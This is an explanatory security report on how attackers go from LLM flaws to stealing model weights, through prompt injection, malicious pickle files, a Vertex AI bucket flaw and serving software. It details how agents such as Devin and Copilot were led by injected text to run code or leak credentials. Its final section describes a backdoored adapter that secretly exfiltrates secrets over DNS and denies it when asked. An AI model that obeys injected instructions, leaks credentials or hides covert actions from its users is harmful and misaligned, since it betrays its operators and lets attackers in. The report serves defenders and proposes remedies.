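# From prompt injection to model theft: how attackers move from other LLM flaws to a model's weights

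## What model theft is and the steps that lead to it

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model from its owner's systems. This report concerns large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text in reply. Companies use them for tasks such as customer support, document search and programming. A company that trains or adapts its own model stores it as a set of files, which an intruder can copy like any others. The company usually also runs applications that pass text from outsiders to the model. A flaw in one of these applications may give an attacker access to the company's systems, which the attacker can then use to try to reach the model files.

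### What there is to steal, and where it sits

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. They determine how the model responds to a given text. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the owner cannot switch that copy off or see what the holder does with it.

Most companies start with an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, which produces a complete new set. It can also leave the base model unchanged and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with that base model. If anyone can download the base model, a thief needs to take only the adapter, which is a much smaller file.

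Two systems routinely handle a model's weights. The model registry stores an organisation's trained models and their versions. The inference server loads the weights and answers requests ("inference" means running a trained model). A chatbot or other application sends text to the inference server and gets text back. It never needs to read the weights, so a company can let an application query a model without letting it copy the model.

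Copies also collect elsewhere. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, a page of guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (a non-profit foundation), counts model parameters among the sensitive assets of a development environment, along with training data, test data and technical documentation. For live systems, OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* adds executables, memory, and any other place where the production environment stores or transfers the parameters. Ordinary habits of releasing and backing up software create further copies. In a typical company, the same model may sit in five places:

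| Place | Why a copy is there | What normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The training job saves the weights at intervals and again at the end | Training jobs, data scientists |
| Model registry | The team keeps approved versions for release | The deployment system, the inference server, engineers |
| Deployment images | Some teams pack the weights into the software bundle that they send to the server | The build system, every machine that starts the bundle |
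| Server memory | The inference server has to load the weights to compute with them | The serving program, administrators of the machine |
| Backups | Routine jobs copy whatever storage they cover | Backup software and its administrators |

Each of these places has its own permissions, and often a different team sets them, so strict access rules on the registry don't protect its backups. Encryption can protect a backup or a disk, but in most set-ups the inference server has to hold the weights unencrypted while it runs.

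### Intrusion and imitation

People use "model theft" to mean two different acts. In an intrusion, the attacker gets into the owner's systems and copies the files that contain the model's weights. In an imitation, the attacker sends the model many questions through its API (the interface through which other software makes requests) and trains another model on the answers. An imitator doesn't need access to the weights and can be an ordinary paying customer.

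Imitating a model also gives an attacker less than copying its full set of weights, which provides the model itself. OWASP (2023), in version 1.1 of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, says that imitation can produce only a partial copy of an LLM. The attacker needs many targeted questions, and some of the answers will be wrong. A variant uses the target's answers to train a different base model, which may then perform much the same tasks.

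The defences also differ. Request limits, checks for unusual series of requests and less detailed API answers all hinder an imitator, but they don't stop someone who reads the weights file from training storage. From here on, "model theft" refers only to intrusion.

In general security work, "exfiltration" means moving stolen data out of the owner's network, and the word has that meaning below. OWASP uses "model exfiltration" for imitation, which is stealing a model through normal use. Its *2. Input threats* lists that term separately from "direct development-time model leak" and "direct runtime model leak".

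A stolen model also makes other attacks easier. The thief can test hostile inputs on the private copy without request limits, access controls or detection systems, then use the ones that work against the owner's live service. OWASP considers many such attacks dramatically easier for someone with access to the model's attributes. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to help steal a model, and use the stolen model to develop further prompt injections.

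### Prompt injection and the terms for an intrusion

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the application (direct injection) or hide it in content that the model will read later, such as a web page, a CV or an email (indirect injection). The text need not be visible to a person, as long as the software passes it to the model, so an employee who asks for a summary of a document may set off instructions they never saw. OWASP compares a model in this position to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate rights on the outsider's behalf.

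The weakness comes from the way LLMs process text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document all reach the model as language, and the model has no reliable way to separate instructions to follow from material to read. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security firm NCC Group, likewise describes a missing separation between data and code. OWASP concluded in 2023 that no fool-proof prevention exists within the LLM, and its advice in 2026 was much the same. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP tells developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

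A successful injection is not yet an intrusion. If the application can only display text, the attacker has changed some text. The attacker gains more when the application acts on the model's output, and the rest of the vocabulary describes what can follow:

- A foothold is the first system or identity inside the organisation that the attacker controls.
- A service account is an identity that software uses, with its own permissions and credentials. Applications, backup jobs and inference servers generally run under one, so a foothold in an application often brings a service account with it.
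- Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the compromised identity was meant to have, for example by turning an ordinary account on a machine into an administrator's.
- Lateral movement means going from one compromised system or identity to others inside the same organisation.

Privilege escalation and lateral movement often alternate. An attacker may need administrator rights on one machine to read a password stored on it, and that password may give access to a second machine, where the attacker again starts with few rights.

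### The five links

An attack path is a sequence of steps from an entry point to a target, where each step makes the next one possible. The path from an LLM flaw to a stolen model has five steps.

1. Entry. The attacker gets something of theirs into a system that processes it. This may be injected text in an email, a tampered model file that an engineer downloads, or a request that triggers a bug in serving software.
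2. Foothold. The entry gives the attacker lasting control of a system or an identity, beyond a single odd reply from a chatbot.
3. Movement. The attacker uses lateral movement, privilege escalation or both to get from the foothold to an identity or a machine closer to the model.
4. Access to the weights. The attacker controls something that can read at least one of the five copies.
5. Exfiltration. The attacker moves the files out of the owner's network.

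A defender can stop a theft along this path by breaking any one link. The path may have fewer than five links. If a support application's service account can read the registry, perhaps because somebody gave all internal applications the same broad role, an attacker with a foothold in that application already has access to the weights, and the third link isn't needed. The path can also start without an LLM. An attacker can get in with a stolen employee password, for example, and better handling of prompt injection won't prevent that. The research institute RAND has catalogued many such attack vectors against model weights, along with corresponding security levels, so LLM flaws are only part of the total risk.

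### How OWASP has described model theft

OWASP is best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks, which many developers and auditors use as checklists. For the first LLM list, a team of nearly 500 experts proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. Model theft ranked tenth. The list therefore reflects expert opinion about which threats were critical rather than a count of thefts.

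OWASP's *LLM10*, the entry from that 2023–24 edition, covers both intrusion and imitation. Its first example is an attacker who reaches the model repository by exploiting a flaw in a company's infrastructure, such as a misconfigured network or application. The second is a disgruntled employee who leaks the model. Most of the remaining examples concern imitation. The entry's attack scenarios add a supply-chain failure that leaks information about the model.

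The entry also mentions prompt injection, but in other roles. OWASP lists it as a way to collect outputs for training a copy of the model, and as a possible cause of side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from indirect traces of a computation, such as how long it takes. In one example, the attacker gets past the model's input filters, carries out a side-channel attack and obtains the weights. OWASP does not explain how getting past a filter would expose the weights, so the example as it stands is of little use to a defender.

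The entry's advice is more useful than its examples. OWASP recommends strong authentication and least privilege (giving each identity only the rights its task requires) for repositories and training environments. It also recommends a central registry with logging, regular review of the repository's access logs, and approval steps for deployment. Finally, it tells companies to restrict the LLM's access to network resources, internal services and APIs.

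That last measure would interrupt the path at the foothold or during movement. The entry does not mention this because it never describes the path from the infrastructure flaw at the start to the copied repository at the end. It also does not connect prompt injection to either.

OWASP describes the first half of the missing route elsewhere in the same document, under prompt injection. In its scenario, an attacker injects instructions that make a support chatbot query private data stores and exploit vulnerable software packages and an email function that does not check the model's output. The attacker ends up running code on the company's systems with escalated privileges. Of the five links, this covers entry, foothold and the start of movement. The scenario stops there, and neither OWASP entry refers to the other. A list that sorts risks by type of flaw will tend to have this gap, since an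 attack path runs across several types. Defenders who work through such a list one item at a time could assign an owner to every item and still have nobody looking at the whole route.

#### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2025 edition has no separate entry for model theft. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that OWASP dropped the entry, but OWASP moved part of its content into *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run the model without adequate limits. The new entry groups denial of service, runaway costs and the cloning of a model's behaviour because all three depend on excessive use.

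This grouping suits imitation but fits intrusion badly. The new entry keeps imitation through the API, the training of a functional equivalent and side-channel attacks. It omits the examples of a repository break-in and an insider, and none of its six attack scenarios involves an intruder inside the company's network. OWASP still recommends some of the older controls, including least privilege for repositories and training environments, a central registry, and limits on the LLM's access to internal services. However, it replaced the review of repository access logs with monitoring for unusual resource consumption. This would help detect a flood of API requests, but copying a file from the registry once with a valid credential doesn't cause such a flood.

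OWASP (2026) dates the later edition, *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten categories, which again include no separate entry for model theft. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it still covers the theft of intellectual property through model cloning and still advises limits on the LLM's access to networks and internal services. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review that quotes the document, OWASP rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry, meaning attackers can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, so the rise has little to do with theft.

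The 2026 edition was also the first to combine the vote with incident data. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the data a quarter of the weight in the ranking and the vote three quarters. Prompt injection kept first place, although it would have fallen out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injections seldom led to serious harm or if the databases recorded them poorly. The data show very little about model theft, because a vulnerability record describes a flaw in a product and often omits what an intruder did afterwards.

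Excessive agency, the risk that an application gives its model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs, rose from sixth place to third. This category bears most directly on the movement link. In OWASP's press release for the new edition (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, describes the task as limiting what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. OWASP now also keeps a second list for agentic applications, in which the model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. A support assistant that can call tools falls under both lists. Invicti notes that the two lists complement each other and that neither is complete on its own.

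### Example – the layout of a fictional company

Tarnby Parcels, a fictional delivery company, answers customer email with the help of an LLM. Three of its systems are relevant.

- The support assistant is an application that opens every email sent to the support address. It can call four tools: one looks up a parcel, one opens a ticket, one fetches a page from the internal help documents and one sends a reply. The assistant runs under its own service account.
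- The inference server is a machine in the company's own network. It loads the model when it starts and then answers requests from the assistant. A second service account lets it read the registry.
- The registry holds one fine-tuned model, a complete set of weights that Tarnby trained on its past correspondence with customers.

When an email arrives, the assistant sends the email's text to the inference server with Tarnby's standing instructions and a description of the tools. If the model's text reply contains a tool request, the assistant's code carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool or write the answer to the customer. The assistant's code, not the model, opens databases and sends messages, using the rights of the assistant's service account.

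Tarnby's inference server loads the weights from the registry each time it starts, not from a deployment image. Copies of the weights are in the registry, its nightly backup, the server's memory, and the storage used for fine-tuning.

The layout resembles the general one in nccdavid, where a language model sits between a front end that accepts user requests and a back end that holds protected data. The paper advises architects to treat the model itself as a potential threat actor and deny it any asset they would deny to an attacker. At Tarnby, that advice applies to the four tools and anything else the assistant's service account can reach.

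## How a prompt injection becomes a foothold

At Tarnby, the model only returns text, and the assistant's code carries out every action. Hidden instructions in an email can change that text, but the text by itself doesn't open a connection, read a file or log in anywhere. nccdavid describes the safest design as one in which the model takes in data and returns a response, but can't access other data or change anything. A request that triggers a bug in the serving software may give an attacker access to the server, but that attack doesn't depend on the model's reply.

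Injected text can reach a server only with help from the application around the model. The application may act on the model's output with its own rights, or it may place something valuable, such as a password, where the model can read it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the compromised application's capabilities limit how severe the outcome can be. Developers commonly open one of three routes.

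### Model output that a program executes

Some applications run code or database queries that the model writes. In a sales-reporting assistant, for example, an employee asks a question, the model writes a query, the application runs it and the model explains the result. The attacker's text can enter through anything the model reads along the way, such as a comment field in a customer record, and make the model write the query the attacker wants.

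The application's mistake is to trust the model's output as if a developer had written it. If the model reads strangers' text, running a query it writes may amount to running one that a stranger typed into a web form, which few developers would do. As nccdavid points out, even one extra comma from the model may change how the next program reads the data in an application that produces tables as comma-separated text.

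The attacker's gain depends on where the output runs and under which identity. Code that runs on the application's server has the rights of the application's service account, which gives the attacker a full foothold. A database query reaches only what the database account may read or change. A script in a web browser reaches one user's session. In a November 2024 case that Brodt and colleagues list, an injection against DeepSeek's web application ran a script in the browser and led to the takeover of a user's account.

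Developers can close this route by not accepting code from the model. They write the queries in advance, and the model supplies only values, such as a parcel number, which the application checks before use. Some products need the model to write free-form code, which should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without credentials or a connection to internal systems. Brodt and colleagues class sandboxing as prevention, while most of the measures they review only lower the risk. However, they rate it as having a high impact on usability and requiring a lot of effort to set up.

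### A tool with more rights than its user

A customer who logs in to Tarnby's website sees only their own parcels. But if the support assistant's lookup tool uses a service account that can read every parcel, an attacker could send an email whose hidden text asks for other customers' deliveries. The model would call the lookup tool, and the reply tool would send the result to the attacker. Each tool would work as its developer intended, and none of the attacker's own code would run.

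Here the application relies on the model to decide which requests are proper. nccdavid warns of the same problem in a system that compares financial records, where the model can read several users' data even though the ordinary user interface blocks such access. nccdavid also warns that developers may leave access checks out of internal interfaces because only the model is supposed to call those interfaces, but anyone who can influence the model can reach them too.

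A prompt injection usually gets the attacker data. It becomes a foothold if the model has a tool that can create an account, change a system's configuration or start a program. In an August 2025 case from the collection by Brodt and colleagues, injected content caused Devin, an autonomous coding agent, to expose a service to the internet.

To stop this, the tool should act with the rights of the person who made the request. The application should take that person's identity from the login, never from the model's output, and the system behind the tool should check it on every call. Tarnby's lookup would then return only the verified customer's parcels.

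This control helps less when the person using the assistant is the victim. If an engineer asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the assistant properly holds the engineer's rights, and hidden text on the page may be able to use all of them. nccdavid proposes dividing the work between two models:

- One model takes the engineer's request and may call tools. It leaves a placeholder where the summary belongs.
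- The other model reads the page and writes the summary. It has no access to confidential data or to tools that change anything.
- Ordinary application code puts the summary in place of the placeholder after the first model has finished.

The model that can use tools never reads the hostile text, so an injection can change only the words the engineer sees. This design suits summaries, but it is harder to apply to an agent that has to choose its next step from what it has just read, as Tarnby's assistant does with every email.

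In another design, the agent commits to a list of steps based on the user's request before it opens any outside content. Injected text then can't add a new tool call, although it may still change the values the agent passes to a tool. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers have found a way around this too, by using injected text to leave a conditional instruction in the conversation that takes effect when the agent plans again after the user's next message.

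### Credentials within the model's reach

A model's context is all the text that the application sends with a request, including the developer's standing instructions. Developers sometimes put an access key there and tell the model to keep it secret. An injection can override that instruction because it is only more text in the context. A filter that blocks the exact key in the output doesn't help much, because the model can write the key in another form. For applications that return only one of two fixed answers, nccdavid describes a slower method in which the attacker asks many yes-or-no questions about the secret and reconstructs it character by character.

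Credentials also sit in the runtime, meaning the files, settings and memory that the application's process can read. This matters most for coding agents, which open files and run commands on a developer's behalf and can read any cloud key or registry token their account has access to. An attacker places text in a code repository, a ticket or a web page, and the agent that reads it copies the secret into something that leaves the company. Brodt and colleagues list two such cases from 2025. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot leaked secrets after reading untrusted repository content, and the AI code editor Cursor leaked credentials after reading a ticket in the task tracker Jira.

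The attacker now has a credential they can use without going through the model. Fixing the injection flaw does not end that access, because someone also has to revoke the credential. The permissions the company gave the credential determine how close the attacker can get to the weights.

The remedy is to keep secrets out of both places. The model should only name the tool to call, and the application's code should then attach the credential. An agent that can run commands should work under an account with no saved keys. If it needs a credential, that credential should expire quickly and work for only one service. Companies can also plant canary tokens, unique markers among sensitive data that trigger an alarm when someone reads or sends them. They are easy to add, but the alarm comes only after the access has happened.

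### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages from first access to the attacker's goal. Brodt and colleagues apply this idea to prompt injection. They call the injected text "promptware" because it behaves like malware once an LLM application carries it out. They examined 36 documented incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of seven stages each one reached. The totals below come from adding up the rows of their case table.

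| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's instructions, which is also known as jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which data and tools the application offers | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in a document store or in the assistant's memory and returns later | 17 |
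| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

An attack can skip stages. Reconnaissance is rare because most attackers write their injections for one known product and don't need to explore it. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet.

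An attacker whose injected text is stored doesn't have to inject it again for each session. The text persists more reliably in an assistant's long-term memory, where it returns in every later conversation, than in a stored email or document, where it returns only if the application happens to retrieve it.

Twenty-two cases reached at least four stages, and none reached more than five. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. This is good evidence that longer attacks are possible against real products, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, because the collection consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations.

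Some of the kill chain's stage names are misleading to readers used to ordinary intrusions. "Privilege escalation" changes which requests the model will carry out, but not the service account's permissions. Brodt and colleagues also say an attacker has a foothold once the injected text is in the model's context, before the attacker controls any system. An attack can therefore pass through five stages of their chain without giving the attacker control of a server.

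#### Movement between agents, users and applications

The kill chain's lateral movement differs most from the network kind. Brodt and colleagues sort it by the boundary that the attack crosses.

On a single device, injected text that reaches one agent can cause another agent in the same application to act. It can also reach other applications that the assistant has permission to open. In a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, a calendar invitation let attackers control smart-home devices and spy through the video-call program Zoom.

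One injection can affect many victims because the injected text can spread from one user's device to another's. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration from March 2024, made an email assistant copy the hostile instructions into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants read them. The text can also spread between applications through a shared store, when one application writes the poisoned content and another reads it.

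In all these forms, the attack spreads as text, and each new stop must be an LLM application that reads the text and follows the instructions in it. The attacker gets only that application's rights. By contrast, an attacker moving through servers and networks uses a credential or a software flaw to get into the next machine and doesn't need an LLM. Tarnby's registry doesn't read text and act on it, so promptware can't spread into it directly. An attacker would need an agent that already has access to the registry, or would have to switch to moving through servers and networks.

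An attacker can use the two kinds of movement in sequence. Suppose an engineer at Tarnby uses a coding assistant that reads support tickets. The support assistant opens a ticket and copies the attacker's text into it. The coding assistant later reads the ticket with the engineer's access rights, which are far broader than the support assistant's. The attacker has moved from customer service into engineering without breaking into any machine. Tarnby could prevent this by treating any ticket that contains customers' words as untrusted, even though the ticket comes from its own system.

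Brodt and colleagues found only three types of defence against lateral movement, and most research has gone into stopping the injection or the jailbreak. Two of the three limit what an agent can reach, either by giving it only the tools its current step requires or by putting a trusted layer between the model and sensitive data. The third compares a model's output with its input to catch text that copies itself.

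### Cases in which injection led to code execution

Five of the 36 cases ended with the attacker's code running on a machine. Three of them, all made public in 2025, concern tools that programmers use:

- GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). The injected text came from source code, an issue report or a web page. It got past the product's controls, persisted and led to code execution.
- Cursor (CVE-2025-54135, known as CurXecute). The text came in a Slack or GitHub message. It bypassed the step in which the user approves an action, and the code ran by way of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.
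- Devin. The agent visited a hostile website, ran the attacker's code and connected to Sliver, a conventional program for controlling a machine remotely.

Brodt and colleagues consider code execution the most severe class of outcome, but their case table has no column for severity scores or fixes. Defenders who use Copilot or Cursor should look up the two CVE numbers in the public vulnerability catalogue to check whether their versions are affected.

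The Devin case matches this definition of a foothold most closely. The attacker used prompt injection only to get in. Once the remote-control program was running, the attacker could keep control without the model or any further injection. Brodt and colleagues note that a new and quite ordinary intrusion can begin from that point.

The attacker's next steps depend on what the machine can access. A sandbox without credentials offers little, while a developer's computer may have access to repositories, cloud accounts and the registry. Agents that run commands should therefore not operate on machines with such access, and they should not be able to change their own approval settings.

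Researchers had demonstrated related attacks before these three cases. The first demonstrations of indirect injection against Bing Chat, in 2023, ended in stolen data or fraud. In August 2024, researchers used a jailbroken model to change a table in an application's database. That October, a hostile web page made Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer for a user, download and run malware that connected to the attacker.

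### How often injection succeeds

Published success rates range from less than 1% to more than 90%, mainly because the tests count different things and use different models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents running on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was highest against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

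Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single-turn attack, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone who emails Tarnby has neither advantage. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates, and an attacker who needs one command to run once may not care what the assistant says afterwards. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate.

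Those models date from 2025, and the newest ones resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a later set of 1,130 attacks from the same organisers, Gray Swan and its partners. They chose attacks that worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so its lead over OpenAI needs independent confirmation.

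The chance of success grows more slowly than the number of attempts would suggest. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, not 20%. Some situations seem to resist nearly everything, while others give way quickly. A defender therefore learns more from the share of scenarios that an attacker ever breaks than from the average over all attempts. Anthropic gives both figures for attackers that improve through practice. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

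| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding, fewer than one attempt in a hundred worked, but the attacker eventually broke about a third of the scenarios. The safeguard in the first two settings inspected content before the model acted on it. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past both. Anthropic notes that attacks are harder in practice than in these tests, because real attackers don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts may expose them.

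OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of test queries, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI tested with the same type of automated attackers it trains against, so an unfamiliar attacker may succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection seldom worked against the previous generation, but injections that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A company whose agents read email and web pages should judge its risk by the results for these indirect attacks.

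Other current models are much weaker. *IterInject* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites its text after each failure. In 248 test cases per model, it succeeded in 86 (35%) against GLM-5.1 and 237 (96%) against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures count a case as lost if any of the attacker's tries worked, so they aren't comparable with the rates per attempt above. Still, a company can't assume its own model is as resistant as the one with the best published result. Even a very low rate leaves some risk for an agent that reads thousands of messages a day, and it is doubtful whether developers can ever fully patch the weakness.

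### Why most injections end with one user's data

An attack succeeds in these tests if it causes a harmful action inside the application, which is usually far from the company's servers. None of the 36 documented cases that Brodt and colleagues collected ended with a copied model, while 20 ended in data theft and five in code execution.

The software developer Simon Willison named three conditions for data theft: the application reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can send something out. An email assistant meets all three in its normal work, so an attacker can steal data through it without running code or obtaining a credential. Data theft seems easier to achieve than direct harm. In *IterInject*, attacks aimed at data theft needed fewer tries on all four models.

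The design of many products further limits what an attacker can do with a prompt injection. Assistants such as Slack AI or Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's messages and documents through fixed functions. An attacker can use injected text to misuse those functions and obtain whatever the user may read, which can include valuable company documents. The attacker doesn't get a command line on the machines that run the service unless the product offers one.

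Attackers may still be able to go further than the figures indicate. Once a researcher has shown that a product leaks private messages, the flaw is proved, and continuing into the vendor's network would usually exceed what the vendor permits. A criminal would have neither reason to stop there.

Coding assistants are the main exception to this pattern, accounting for seven of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026. They read text from outsiders, run commands and often have saved credentials within reach. Tarnby's support assistant, with its four tools, would most likely leak parcel records. The engineer's coding assistant could leak a registry token, so a company in Tarnby's position should restrict the coding assistant first.

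## Entry through model files, datasets and serving software

An attacker who gets in through a chatbot usually has no direct access to the model's files at first. Flaws in the software that stores, loads and serves models can give an attacker access to the systems that hold the weights, or to the weights themselves. An engineer may open a model file that runs hidden code, or load a dataset whose settings do the same. An inference server may have a bug that lets an outsider take it over. None of these attacks depends on a model following injected text.

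### Model files that run code

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes that the program can save and later turn back into the same object. Python programmers often do this with pickle, a module that comes with the language, or joblib, a library that relies on pickle. A model's pickle file holds both the model's numbers and instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other code on the machine.

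Whoever writes a pickle file can therefore choose what runs on the computer that opens it. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the code runs during loading, before the program can check what it has received. Python's documentation warns that pickle is unsafe for this reason, according to Cyber Security 360's *Doppi agenti*. Attackers have also used the weakness in practice. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, cite malicious pickle files that their employer, the software company JFrog, found on public model hubs.

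The hidden code runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. On an engineer's computer, this may give it access to saved cloud keys. On an inference server, it can use the server's service account and usually read the weights in memory.

The safetensors format is safer because it stores the weights as plain data, so a program that reads the file has no instructions to execute. Using it protects better than scanning pickle files for suspicious content, because a scanner has to recognise each new way of hiding malicious code. Some models also come with separate Python code that a loader may run whatever the format of the weights, so companies should turn that option off or review the code first. A team that still needs an old pickle file can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

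### Pickle in the Middle

In June 2026 Unit 42 published details of a flaw in the Python software development kit (SDK) for Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and serving models. The flaw combined pickle with a mistake in cloud storage.

When a developer uploads a model, the SDK copies the files to a bucket, a named container in cloud storage, and then adds the model to the Vertex AI registry. A Google-managed service account reads the files from the bucket, and Google's serving infrastructure loads them when the developer deploys the model.

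Unit 42 found two faults in the way the SDK chose the bucket:

- Predictable name. If the developer didn't specify a bucket, the SDK built a name from the project's ID and its region. Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name in advance. No two buckets in Google Cloud can share a name, so the attacker could also take it first.
- Missing ownership check. The SDK checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not whose it was. If the attacker had already created it, the SDK uploaded the victim's model there.

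The attacker needed their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, but no password, phishing message or foothold. The attack worked only if the developer relied on the victim's default bucket and that bucket did not yet exist in that region, as when a project is new to Vertex AI there.

#### What the replaced model could reach

Unit 42 used the attacker's control of the bucket to swap the model for a malicious one. It had to do this within the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service account read the file. An automated function detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the file after 1.4 seconds. When the victim later deployed the model, the serving software opened the pickle-based file and ran Unit 42's code, and the victim saw no sign that anything had changed.

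That code obtained an access token for the service account of the serving container and sent it out. The token's rights went well beyond the one deployment. In Unit 42's test environment it could:

- read the model files of other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights
- list the victim's datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and see who had access to the datasets
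- read logs that revealed the names of server clusters, other active deployments and the addresses of Google's internal software images.

The stolen model came from a different deployment than the one Unit 42 had tampered with, so a service account with narrower rights would have prevented that part of the theft. Unit 42 had also reached other models on Vertex AI in its earlier ModeLeak research.

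Unit 42 concentrates on the replaced file, but the attacker could steal a model before replacing anything. Once the SDK has uploaded the victim's files to the attacker's bucket, the attacker has a copy. This theft doesn't require the token or depend on replacing a file in time, and it would work just as well with safetensors files. Unit 42 measured the timing of the replacement with a test file of only 601 bytes. An LLM's files are usually at least tens of millions of times larger, so the timing might be different for them.

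#### The repair

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it top priority and top severity. Version 1.144.0 of the SDK, released on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket's name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing check, which is described as bucket ownership verification in the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.148.0*.

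The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation in the wild, though a victim might not have noticed an attack because the upload appeared to work normally. Neither Unit 42 nor Google had listed a CVE number for the flaw at the time of publication, so a company that finds outdated software by matching CVE numbers may overlook it.

The faulty code was in the SDK, which runs on the customer's side. The Hacker News advises companies to check the SDK version in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as production services. They should also name a bucket they control for every upload, so that the SDK never has to pick one.

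This second measure is worth having even with the update installed, because Google had only recently fixed a similar flaw. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe CVE-2026-2473, a predictable bucket name in Vertex AI Experiments, and list model theft among its consequences. Version 1.133.0 fixed it, but Unit 42 then found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, so developers who had installed the earlier fix were still exposed.

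### Weights trained to misbehave

A company that accepts only safetensors files keeps hidden code from running when it loads a model, but the model itself may have been trained to attack the company. Haryati and Zychlinski tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a model anyone can download. They trained an adapter for it in about three hours on one Apple computer.

The adapter made the model check whether it had access to a tool that runs commands. If it did, its first reply in a conversation included a command that read a secret from the surrounding software environment and sent it out in DNS queries. The model then answered the user's question as usual. DNS queries are the lookups that computers make to turn a name into a network address, and many companies allow them even when they block other outgoing traffic, because little works without them.

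The hidden behaviour appeared in all 45 trials of the main test. In a sandbox that blocked everything except DNS, the model delivered the secret in five of the six formats for tool requests that Haryati and Zychlinski tried. They also tested several checks that a cautious buyer might rely on:

- Instructions not to run commands failed in all 20 trials.
- Direct questions about what the model had just done produced no admission in any of 10 trials.
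- An ordinary quality test showed nothing wrong. With the adapter, the model solved 12 of 12 small tasks, against 11 without it.
- A trial in a plain chat window would also have found nothing, because the model behaved normally when it had no command tool.

File scanners cannot help here because the file contains only numbers. A digital signature shows who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a harmful model.

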